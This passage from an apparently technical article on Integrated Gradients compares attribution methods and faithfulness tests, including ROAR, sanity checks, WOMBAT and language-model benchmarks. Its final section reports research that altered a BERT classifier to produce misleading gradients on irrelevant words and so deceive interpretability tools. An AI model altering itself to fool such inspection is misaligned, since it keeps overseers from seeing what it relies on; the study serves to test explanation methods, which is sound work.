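Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, use this contrast to study a model that starts from a masked answer and fills it in over 64 steps. The prompts list facts about invented categories and ask which of two the subject belongs to. The two target answers differ only in the option they name. The baseline masks the whole prompt, which suits a model trained on masked text. Aswal and Hudelot apply IG at each layer and step with 12 points, then sum the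 coordinates with their signs, so a positive score marks a token that favours the correct option.

When the model answered correctly, the positive scores fell mainly on the chain of facts leading to the answer, well above chance. When it chose the wrong option, the tokens that supported its choice were mainly in the facts it had cited. Aswal and Hudelot present the method as a first check that takes little compute, to be run before experiments that intervene on the model.

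### Combining many output tokens

The user can run IG separately for each output token instead of once for the whole answer. The result is a table with one row per output token and one column per prompt token, which Captum displays as a heatmap. If each row explains a log-probability and all rows use the same baseline, then by Linearity the rows add up to the prompt scores from one run on the whole answer's log-probability.

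The equality no longer holds if the software normalises each row before adding. A comma that barely depended on the prompt then counts as much as the name or number the user asked for.

Recent comparisons often run IG with few points, perhaps to save computation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* used 16, and Walker and Ewetz used 20. Completeness checks on similar models suggest that these numbers are too low, so a poor result for IG in these studies may be partly due to numerical error.

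Summing the rows has another limitation when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose the prompt gives two prices, the model writes "The total is 12 dollars" while reasoning, and its final line repeats "12". The model can copy that number from its reasoning, which the software holds fixed. An attribution of the final line to the prompt may therefore give the prices little credit, even though the reasoning depended on them.

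Walker and Ewetz address this by also attributing each generated sentence to the ones before it. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that each sentence's incoming scores add up to 1. Then they trace the influence back through the generated sentences to the prompt. Suppose a reasoning sentence gets 0.9 from prompt sentence A and 0.1 from B, and the final answer gets 0.8 from the reasoning sentence and 0.2 directly from B. Including the influence through the reasoning sentence raises A's score for the answer from 0 to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and B's from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

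They tested this on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, measuring the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. With IG as the underlying method, the share rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from 0.38 to 0.41 for a Qwen model with 4 billion. It fell slightly for the two models with 8 billion parameters. The procedure also discards all evidence against the answer, and its scores no longer add up to a change in the model's output. Walker and Ewetz say that negative scores would make the totals unstable as they pass along the chain.

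FlashTrace also works backwards through the reasoning to the original input. At each stage, the important reasoning tokens become weighted targets for the next (*Tracing the Evidence*, 2026).

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the chain by treating the reasoning and the answer as one target. It replaces chosen prompt tokens with EOS, measures the change in the log-probability of the entire response, and divides that change among those tokens. A prompt word's score therefore includes its effect on the reasoning as well as on the answer. The scores keep their signs, so they can be added up over a name, a sentence or a passage.

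Unlike IG, DeltaTrace replaces derivatives with ratios of finite changes, as DeepLIFT does, so it probably shares DeepLIFT's failure to satisfy Implementation Invariance. It needs only two forward runs and one backward pass. The same target works equally well with IG.

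## What an attribution says about changing the input

IG attributions divide the difference in output between the baseline and the input among the features. People often use them to decide what to change, such as which words to delete from a prompt, but two other quantities describe the effect of a change. The deletion effect is the drop in output from resetting a single feature to its baseline value. The local effect is the gradient at the input multiplied by a small change in the feature.

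### A product and a redundancy

For F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the output is 6. The slope for x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the straight line from baseline to input and averages 1.5, so IG attributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to x₁. The slope for x₂ averages 1, so x₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3. Deleting either feature by setting it to 0 lowers the output by 6. At the input, the slopes are 3 and 2, so adding 0.1 to x₁ raises the output by 0.3, while adding 0.1 to x₂ raises it by 0.2.

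The function F = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) outputs 1 if either feature is 1. With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the slope for x₁ is 1 − x₂, which falls from 1 to 0 along the line from baseline to input. The same holds for x₂ by symmetry, so IG attributes 1/2 to each feature, even though resetting either one alone to 0 leaves the output at 1.

| Quantity | x₁x₂ at (2, 3) | 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) at (1, 1) |
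|---|---|---|
| IG attributions | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Deletion effects | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Slopes at the input | 3 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Effect of deleting both features | 6 | 1 |

Deleting a feature can change the output even if the feature's IG attribution is zero. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), IG attributes nothing to x₂, yet setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

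### When IG and the deletion effect agree

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the deletion effect is also a change multiplied by an average slope. IG averages the slope as all the features move from the baseline to the input, whereas the deletion effect averages it as only feature i moves and the others stay at their actual values. In the product example, x₂ stays at 3 when only x₁ moves, so the slope for x₁ is always 3 and the deletion effect is 2 × 3 = 6.

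The two quantities are equal if the model is additive, meaning that the output is a constant plus a separate function of each feature:

F(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

This holds because the slope for feature i, fᵢ′(xᵢ), doesn't depend on the other features, so its average is the same whether or not they move. Multiplying that average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ) in both cases. For the same reason, deleting a group of features from an additive model removes exactly the sum of their attributions from its output.

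Even when IG matches the effect of deleting a feature, it can differ from the effect of a small change. The one-ReLU function is additive because it has only one feature. At x = 2, its IG attribution and deletion effect are both 1, but its slope is 0. Ancona and colleagues compared five methods, including gradient times input, and proved that all five correctly predict the effect of deleting every group of features only if the model is linear.

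### How interactions drive them apart

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the output as a Taylor series around the baseline. Some terms of the series contain a single feature, and both IG and the deletion effect credit those terms entirely to that feature. Other terms multiply several features together, and these are the interactions. IG divides each interaction in proportion to the exponents, as it did for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, while the deletion effect gives the whole interaction to every feature in it. It follows that

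deletion effect of i − IG attribution of i = Σ (1 − i's share) × (interaction term)

where the sum covers every interaction that includes feature i.

The product has one interaction, equal to 6, and IG gives each feature half of it, so the deletion effect is 3 more than the IG attribution. The redundancy example expands to x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so each feature contributes 1 by itself and the interaction is −1. IG gives each feature 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the deletion effect is 1 − 1 = 0. ReLU networks have no Taylor series in general, but the result applies to versions that use softplus instead.

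Deng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that scores a scene as a study room:

F = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book

Each feature is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three objects present, the score is 5. IG attributes 3.67 to the book and 0.67 each to the desk and the lamp. Removing the book alone lowers the score by 5, and removing only the desk or only the lamp lowers it by 2. These deletion effects add up to 9, which Deng and colleagues count as a fault because the same interaction is credited three times. That is a good reason not to use deletion effects to divide up the score, but they still correctly give the change in score when one object is removed, such as the drop of 2 for the lamp.

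*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the deletion effect as an estimate of the Shapley value that uses only one combination of the other features. It calls this estimate unbiased when the deleted features are independent of the rest, but independence is not enough if the model combines the features. In the product example, each feature has a Shapley value of 3 and a deletion effect of 6, even if the two features are independent in the data.

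### Small changes around the input

Ancona and colleagues use two investments to explain the difference between contribution and local effect. Suppose a person puts x₁ = $100,000 into one investment and x₂ = $1,000 into another, and their capital in ten years will be 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The first investment will contribute $105,000 of the total and the second only $10,000. But an extra dollar should go into the second, where it would add $10 to the total instead of $1.05.

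A positive attribution doesn't mean that raising the feature further will raise the output, as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies. They tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the output's change in networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature rose or when it fell. On some of the tabular data, the gradient predicted this much better than chance, while IG was usually close to chance. On images, no method was much better than chance. The results were similar for limits between 1% and 50%, so the gradient doesn't reliably predict the effect of every small change to a trained network's input.

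Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results for patient survival. The min example shows that near-zero IG attributions don't justify that kind of conclusion either.

### Predicting the effect of each perturbation

Masking replaces a feature with a fixed value, while shrinking multiplies it by a number below 1. The table shows what several perturbations do to the two examples and which quantity predicts the result.

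| Perturbation | Change for the product | Change for the redundancy | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask x₁ with 0 | −6 | 0 | Deletion effect |
| Mask both with 0 | −6 | −1 | Sum of the IG attributions |
| Shrink x₁ by 10% | −0.6 | 0 | 10% of gradient times input |
| Shrink both by 10% | −1.14 | −0.01 | 10% of gradient times input, summed (approximate) |
| Add noise of typical size 0.1 to x₁ | About ±0.3 | 0 | Size of the gradient times size of the noise |

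Masking a feature gives exactly the deletion effect if the replacement is the baseline value. One can instead average the output over values that are plausible given the rest of the input, which avoids unnatural inputs but needs a model of the data. A word that is easy to guess from context may then show little effect, because most of the replacements are the original word.

Moving the whole input part of the way towards the baseline changes the output by the sum of the IG integrals over just that part of the line. If the move covers 30% of the distance, for example, the change depends only on the gradients between α = 0.7 and α = 1. In the 2016 experiment with dimmed photographs, the class probability had usually levelled off by α = 0.2, so dimming such a photograph by half would barely change the probability, and the full IG attributions would greatly overstate the effect.

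Shrinking a word's embedding is the same as moving it towards the baseline only if the baseline is zero. If the baseline is the embedding of a mask token, shrinking moves the word's embedding towards zero instead. For a small amount of shrinking, the relevant score is the gradient times the embedding, not the gradient times the difference between the embedding and the baseline.

Small random noise is as likely to raise the output as to lower it, so its average effect is close to zero. Its main effect is to make the output vary, by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient, not its sign. The effect of larger noise also depends on how the gradient changes around the input.

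Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the "infidelity" of a set of scores as the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict for a perturbation and the actual change. The best scores depend on the perturbation. They are the gradient for a tiny change to one feature, and they correspond to the deletion effect for setting one feature to zero. When the perturbation moves the whole input to the baseline, all complete attributions do equally well, so IG's accuracy there is no evidence that it has divided the credit correctly among the features.

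In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove that no single explanation can be accurate for every kind of perturbation unless the model is as simple as the explanation. They also trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features, then perturbed the features each method ranked least important. When they set these features to zero, IG, gradient times input and the deletion effect were among the best at finding features that hardly mattered. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the best methods were the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

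### Choosing a ranking

The user can find the token whose deletion matters most by measuring the effect of deleting each token. For a prompt of 200 tokens, this takes less computation than IG with 500 points. For very long prompts, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates the effects of all single-token deletions together. It gives each token a continuous weight from 0 (keep) to 1 (delete), and measures the exact effects for the few tokens whose estimates vary most. An image can have far too many pixels to test one at a time, so IG is more practical for images unless the user masks patches.

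IG often ranks features better than the deletion effect does when many are removed at once. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from a handwritten zero in the order each method gave. The deletion effect's order changed the score more for the first 20 or so pixels, and IG's order did better after that. Many white pixels in the middle of the digit may each matter little while the others are present, but matter a great deal together.

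The gradient suits noise and small adjustments, but it can sometimes rank the effects of deletions well too. *Jacobian Scopes* scores tokens by their local influence on a language model's whole predicted distribution or on its uncertainty. In tests that removed tokens, these scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. *SInGE* (2022), a method for pruning neurons, instead integrates the gradients along a path that brings a neuron down to zero, because an abrupt jump to zero may go beyond the range where the local gradient is informative.

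### Signed or absolute scores

To lower the output by masking features, the user should rank them by signed score and start with the most positive. In the earlier example of σ(4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), where x₂ has a negative attribution, deleting x₁ lowers the output from 0.731 to 0.047. A user who ranks by absolute value might then delete x₂ as well, which raises the output to 0.269.

Using the absolute values of the scores makes sense when a change in the output matters in either direction, as with random noise. The signs also need checking on complex models. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods, including IG, often got the sign wrong on the image classifier Inception V3. Running the model once on the changed input is enough to check whether the output moves in the predicted direction.

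### Single features, groups and coordinates

Deleting one feature at a time can't reveal redundancy, so the user also needs to delete groups. A prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, but the ten tokens with the highest IG attributions form only 45. IG is useful for choosing these tokens because it still assigns attribution to redundant features. Whole phrases or sentences are also natural groups. For images, Yeh and colleagues recommend removing squares, since a few scattered missing pixels can mostly be inferred from the pixels around them.

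Testing a group of features by deleting it can give the opposite result from testing it by keeping only that group. In the redundancy example, x₁ alone is enough to keep the output at 1, but deleting x₁ has no effect. In the product example, x₁ alone gives an output of 0, but deleting it removes the entire output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that standard measures based on keeping and deleting can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the purpose of the explanation must justify the choice of measure. Someone shortening a prompt needs to know which parts are enough to preserve the output, while someone removing a suspicious instruction needs to know how the output would change without it.

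For text, masking should normally apply to whole tokens, with each token scored by the sum of its coordinate attributions. In the toy review classifier, masking "film" lowers the output from 0.953 to 0.881. Setting only its first coordinate to zero lowers the output to 0.269, because the negative second coordinate remains. This drop is larger, but the resulting vector (0, −3) doesn't represent the absence of "film" or any other word.

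Changing individual coordinates makes more sense when the aim is to move the output as far as possible with a small change to the embedding. If the distance moved is limited, the best direction is along the gradient to raise the output, or against it to lower the output. The output then changes by roughly the distance times the gradient's length.

### Ranking again after each change

Deleting one feature can change how much the others contribute. For example, F = x₁x₂ + 2x₃ outputs 8 at (2, 3, 1), and IG with a baseline of zeros attributes 3, 3 and 2 to the three features. A user who deletes the top two lowers the output by 6. But x₂ contributes nothing once x₁ is gone, so a user who recomputes the attributions after deleting x₁ will delete x₃ next and lower the output by all 8.

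Ranking the features again after each deletion does not make up for a poor first choice. Let F = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 0.1x₃ at (1, 1, 1), and suppose the user may delete two features. The deletion effects are 0, 0 and 0.1, so the user deletes x₃ first. The other two still have deletion effects of 0, so the total drop after deleting either one is 0.1. IG ranks x₁ and x₂ first, and deleting both lowers the output by 1.

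Repeated ranking also takes more computation. Removing 10 of 100 tokens one at a time, and remeasuring the deletion effects before each removal, takes 955 model runs instead of 100. Removing several tokens between rankings saves runs but can miss interactions among those tokens.

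## Tests of whether the attributions are faithful

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because they doubted that experiments could show whether an attribution is faithful. The same test result can come from a bad attribution, a misbehaving network or an unnatural test image. They thought unnatural inputs were less of a problem for linear and logistic models, which are too simple for a missing feature to cause strange interactions.

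"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" describes a test that measures how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. But a network can also use the surroundings. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG highlighted the leaf as well as the insect. That could be an error by IG, or the network may use leaves to recognise butterflies.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) does not measure faithfulness. It shows IG maps of several photographs beside gradient-times-input maps, and its claim that IG better reflects the distinctive features rests on visual comparison. The retina example compares the attributions with the visible lesions in a single image. These examples illustrate the method but don't test its faithfulness, because a map can match what a person would look at and still misrepresent how the network produced its output.

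### Deletion and insertion curves

Most later researchers ran removal tests despite the objection. They removed features from the input in order of attribution, highest first (deletion), or added them to an empty input in the same order (insertion). The score is the area under the curve of the network's outputs, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

The earlier example F = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 0.1x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where IG ranks x₃ last and the deletion effects rank it first, gives these scores:

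| Order | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.40 | 1, 1, 1.1 | 1.03 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.77 |

IG's ordering of the features scores highest on both tests. But the tests use only the order, so a method that gave the three features 50, 40 and 1 would get the same scores as IG, which gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

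### Fake-news classifiers

For text, researchers often remove a fixed number k of the top-ranked tokens instead of drawing a whole curve. If f is the output and S is the set of those tokens, the two usual measures are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(S alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the tokens lowers the output. Low sufficiency is also good because it means that the tokens support the output by themselves.

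In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) used these measures to compare IG with LIME and SHAP. They trained an LSTM, which reads the words in sequence, and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short phrases, on the ISOT collection of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles. They ran IG with 32 to 50 points and a baseline of padding tokens. The table also gives the average drop in output as the top tokens are removed one by one, and the number of tokens that had to be removed before the label changed.

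| Network | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Average drop | Tokens to change label | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | IG | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 | 4.78 | 0.16 |
| CNN | LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 4.95 | 0.74 |
| CNN | SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.93 | 1.25 |
| LSTM | IG | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 9.85 | 24.34 |
| LSTM | LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 | 9.65 | 4.45 |
| LSTM | SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 | 9.47 | 4.69 |

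IG was the best and fastest method on the CNN. On the LSTM it was by far the slowest, and SHAP did better on every measure of quality.

The LSTM figures are hard to reconcile. Comprehensiveness is the drop after the last removal, so an average drop of 0.44 and a final drop of 0.01 would mean the output fell and then almost completely recovered. Perhaps the two measures used different numbers of tokens. The sample may also have been small, since every average in the column for changing the label is a multiple of 1/60.

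The test also favours IG in one respect, because it replaces deleted tokens with padding, which is IG's baseline. Siwek and colleagues acknowledge that padding can produce unnatural text and distort the LSTM's behaviour in particular. They advise against comparing scores between the two networks.

### Large language models

In January 2026, Xin Huang and Antoni Chan published a broader comparison, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They tested IG, seven other methods and random scores on Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The tasks were to classify film reviews (IMDb) and single sentences from reviews (SST-2), answer yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), answer "why" questions about stories, and continue Wikipedia biographies.

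The paper's main tests use soft masking. Each token has a score between 0 and 1, and the software keeps the token's embedding with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. It then measures how much the model's next-token distribution changes, as a fraction of the change when all embeddings are zero. For comprehensiveness, it reverses the probabilities, so the embeddings of high-scoring tokens are the most likely to be set to zero.

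Earlier versions of this test favored methods that give high scores to everything, because those methods keep more of the text. For IMDb reviews on Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and IG kept 18, and random scores did better on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089. To remove this advantage, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen to give them a set average. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 and keeps their order. They repeat the test for 19 averages from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better for both measures.

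On sufficiency, IG averaged 0.504 with one of the two models and 0.458 with the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. The best methods scored only slightly higher than IG, at 0.505 and 0.467. On comprehensiveness, IG scored 0.864 with one model, compared with 0.779 for random scores, but IG and random scores tied at 0.499 with the other model. Gradient times input scored at least as high as IG in three of these four comparisons. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text.

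Results on the larger Llama-3.1 70B were similarly mixed. IG had the best sufficiency of any method on both sentiment datasets, and its sufficiency averaged 0.601 over the five tasks, against 0.510 for random scores. Its average comprehensiveness was 0.366, slightly below the 0.377 for random scores.

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the three classification tasks, changing 5% of the tokens at a time. They recorded how often the predicted label differed from the original, so a high score is good for deletion and a low one is good for insertion. Value zeroing, one of the methods in the table, blanks out one token's representation at a time and measures the effect. ReAGent replaces tokens with words that a second language model suggests.

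| Method | Deletion, Llama | Deletion, Mistral | Insertion, Llama | Insertion, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.150 | 0.162 |
| Attention weights | 0.276 | 0.302 | 0.152 | 0.143 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Gradient times input | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.144 | 0.142 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| IG | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
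| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.233 | 0.212 | 0.218 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.224 |

IG's small lead over random deletion came mostly from the questions about passages. On IMDb reviews, deleting words in IG's order changed the label less often than deleting them at random, with scores of 0.169 against 0.177 on Llama and 0.173 against 0.189 on Mistral.

Numerical error may explain some of these poor results, since IG used only 16 points to approximate the integral and the study doesn't report completeness errors. The comparison also favours Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, because they chose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model by its scores on the same tests. Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention, and it had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models.

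### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had tried to meet the objection to unnatural inputs by retraining. Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), has three steps:

1. Compute the attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, such as the top half, with a constant value in every image.
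3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. A larger fall counts in the method's favour. Retraining makes images with missing pixels familiar to the network. Accuracy fell far more without retraining than with it, either because the altered images had confused the original network or because the new one had learned to rely on the remaining pixels.

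IG did badly on this test. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found IG weak, and noted that it was not good at finding the pixels that contributed most, even though it satisfies completeness and sensitivity. The main features of the object were still visible after IG's top pixels were removed.

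Scattered pixels are a likely reason, since a new network can infer the removed pixels from their neighbours. The 2021 paper offers some evidence for this, because smoothing its own method's maps raised their ROAR result to about the level of the best ones. Smooth maps may therefore score well on ROAR because they remove whole regions, whether or not the original network used every pixel in them.

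The retrained network also has information that the original lacked, because the positions of the missing pixels are a clue to the label, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures a series of new networks, so it indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular network used.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, and the original network uses only x₁. IG correctly gives x₂ zero attribution, so ROAR removes x₁ first. The retrained network can use x₂ instead and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible score. IG's low scores on photographs therefore show that other pixels could replace its top pixels, but not that the original network did not use them.

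Retraining also takes a lot of computation. The 2019 pruning study needed 120 training runs to test eight methods at five levels of removal, with three repeats of each, and did not include ImageNet. The language-model comparison of January 2026 used soft masking, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Randomised weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a map depends on what the network has learned. One check replaces the trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer from the output down. The other trains the same architecture on data with shuffled labels, so the labels have no real connection to the inputs. If the map stays much the same, it can't be explaining what the trained network learned.

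The plain gradient passed both checks, and guided backpropagation failed. For some methods, the conclusion depended on whether the researchers compared the maps by appearance or by pixel ranking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes IG's results as very similar to those of gradient times input, whose map of a bird kept the bird's outline throughout the randomisation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the same effect without randomisation. Given a handwritten 3, gradient times input produces a visible 3 no matter which digit's score it is explaining.

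*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) traces IG's failure on images to the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which doesn't depend on the weights. It concludes that IG is not necessarily an edge detector.

A linear model with four pixels shows how this happens. If the image is (0, 0, 1, 1) and the baseline is black, each attribution is the pixel's value times its weight.

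| Weights | Attributions |
|---|---|
| Trained: 5, 2, 3, −1 | 0, 0, 3, −1 |
| Random: −2, 4, −1, 2 | 0, 0, −1, 2 |

Both maps highlight the two white pixels, although their order has reversed. Both are exactly right, because a black pixel contributes nothing to a linear score relative to a black baseline, even in an untrained model. Failing the visual check therefore doesn't prove that IG is wrong, but it does mean that a recognisable outline of the object is no evidence of what the network learned. A user can check how much of a map comes from the image alone by recomputing it with random weights.

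### Networks with known rules

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about what rule a network uses by building one whose rule they already know. In October 2026, Matuszek and colleagues did this with WOMBAT, a set of 14 hand-built networks that each detect one chemical pattern. An attribution method should rank the atoms in the pattern above all the others, and any other ranking is an error in the method.

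The test used up to 10,000 molecules that contain the pattern and 10,000 that don't for most methods, and at most 100 of each for the slowest methods. The score is the chance that a random atom from the pattern ranks above a random atom outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each network comes in two versions. One outputs the largest activation at any atom, and the other combines the atoms so that the output levels off at 1 once the pattern is present. The table gives averages over the 14 networks.

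| Method | Largest activation | Output that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

The last three methods are specific to networks that process graphs. The right-hand column shows the effect of saturation, since both methods that rely on the gradient at the input drop to chance level. IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns.

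With the largest-activation version, IG's attributions were perfect for only one pattern. If a molecule contains a pattern twice, the maximum passes the gradient to only one copy, so the other gets no attribution.

IG's remaining errors come from the path it integrates along. In one molecule, IG ranked a carbon atom outside the pattern above a nitrogen group inside it. Fading that carbon in or out by itself never changes the output. But IG fades in all the atoms together, and near the point where the network starts to detect the pattern, the extra carbon increases its neighbour's activity. This makes the carbon's gradient briefly positive, which adds to its attribution. IG made errors on two molecules for this pattern and on about 15% of molecules for another.

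Matuszek and colleagues used this finding to build a network for which IG gives misleading attributions. The original network detects a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another atom, and IG explains it perfectly. The new version sends the same information through several extra layers that also depend on neighbouring atoms. It detects the pattern just as reliably on a sample of a million molecules, but IG ranks the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of cases. The average score is still 0.97, so a high average can hide errors in most molecules.

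This doesn't violate Implementation Invariance, because the networks compute different functions. They agree on real molecules but differ on the partly faded ones along IG's path.

WOMBAT shows that these errors can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they happen in trained networks. The scores use the absolute values of the attributions, so they don't test whether the signs are correct. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT mainly as a leaderboard and recommend it for studying individual failures.

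### Hidden messages in long prompts

We can't read a rule off a trained language model, but researchers can design a prompt whose relevant words they know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), hid a sentence containing a made-up password in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. They counted the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question as relevant, and measured the share of the total attribution that went to these parts.

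The study tested gradient times input but not IG. On Llama-2 7B, gradient times input placed 12.2% of the attribution on the relevant tokens in prompts of 1,000 tokens, and 1.7% in prompts of 4,000. Spreading the attribution evenly would place 7.5% and 1.9% on them. Between the same two prompt lengths, the share fell from 21.2% to 6.6% for AT2, the best existing method, and from 41.8% to 18.8% for the study's own method, which adjusts the model's attention.

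Some of this decline would happen even if a method stayed equally good at telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, because thousands of tiny errors add up. Comparing the average attribution per token removes that effect. At 1,000 tokens, gradient times input gave a relevant token about 1.7 times as much attribution as an irrelevant one on average. At 4,000 tokens it gave 0.9 times as much, so the method had become worse at telling them apart.

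The test assumes that the irrelevant text doesn't influence the answer. That assumption is reasonable for the choice of password, but the extra text may still change the model's confidence. IG might do better than gradient times input here because it avoids some saturation, but that needs to be measured separately.

### Whether masked inputs are a fair test

The objection from 2017 still applies to most of these tests. Retraining adds the altered inputs to the training data, but it replaces the network under study. Soft masking doesn't change the network, but a prompt with half its embeddings set to zero is hardly natural text, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

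Siwek and colleagues suggest reading the scores only as comparisons between methods. This helps if unfamiliar inputs affect every method equally, but they may not. One method might delete scattered function words and another a whole phrase, leaving inputs that are unfamiliar in different ways. Deleting tokens at random is a useful control, because any method that can't beat it has shown no benefit on that test. Picard and colleagues proved that the replacement value can also decide which method scores best.

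The objection is much weaker when the user intends to mask something. Masking ten words of a prompt and running the classifier shows how it responds to the masked prompt, however unnatural that prompt is. The difficulty is in concluding that the model relied on those words in the original prompt. WOMBAT supports that conclusion for its own networks, where a zeroed atom is provably the same as a missing one, but for a trained language model it remains an assumption.

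### Altering a network to mislead its gradients

The tests so far assume that nobody has tried to deceive the tester. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) built a deceptive model by merging a BERT classifier with a small second network that had almost no effect on the predictions but produced large gradients at irrelevant words. In sentiment classification, the merged model's predictions matched the original's on 99% of sentences.

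The table shows how often the first word of a sentence got the highest attribution. For the last column, the researchers also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients.

| Method | Original | Merged | Merged, with small gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| IG | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

IG was the most resistant method, and its attributions hardly changed until the extra fine-tuning. Even then, the effect depended on the task. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, IG ranked the first word highest in only 5.6% of cases. With a classifier that used gender to tell surgeons from physicians, the merged model kept the two other methods from revealing the role of the pronouns, but IG still gave the pronouns above-average attributions.

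A small, rapid ripple in the output can mislead gradient times input but has little effect on IG. Let F = x₁ + 0.01 × sin(1000x₂), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 for both features. Changing x₂ can't move the output by more than 0.02, but the gradient with respect to x₂ at the input is 5.6, compared with 1 for x₁. Gradient times input therefore ranks x₂ first. IG adds up the ripple's rises and falls along the path, which nearly cancel, and gives x₂ only 0.008.

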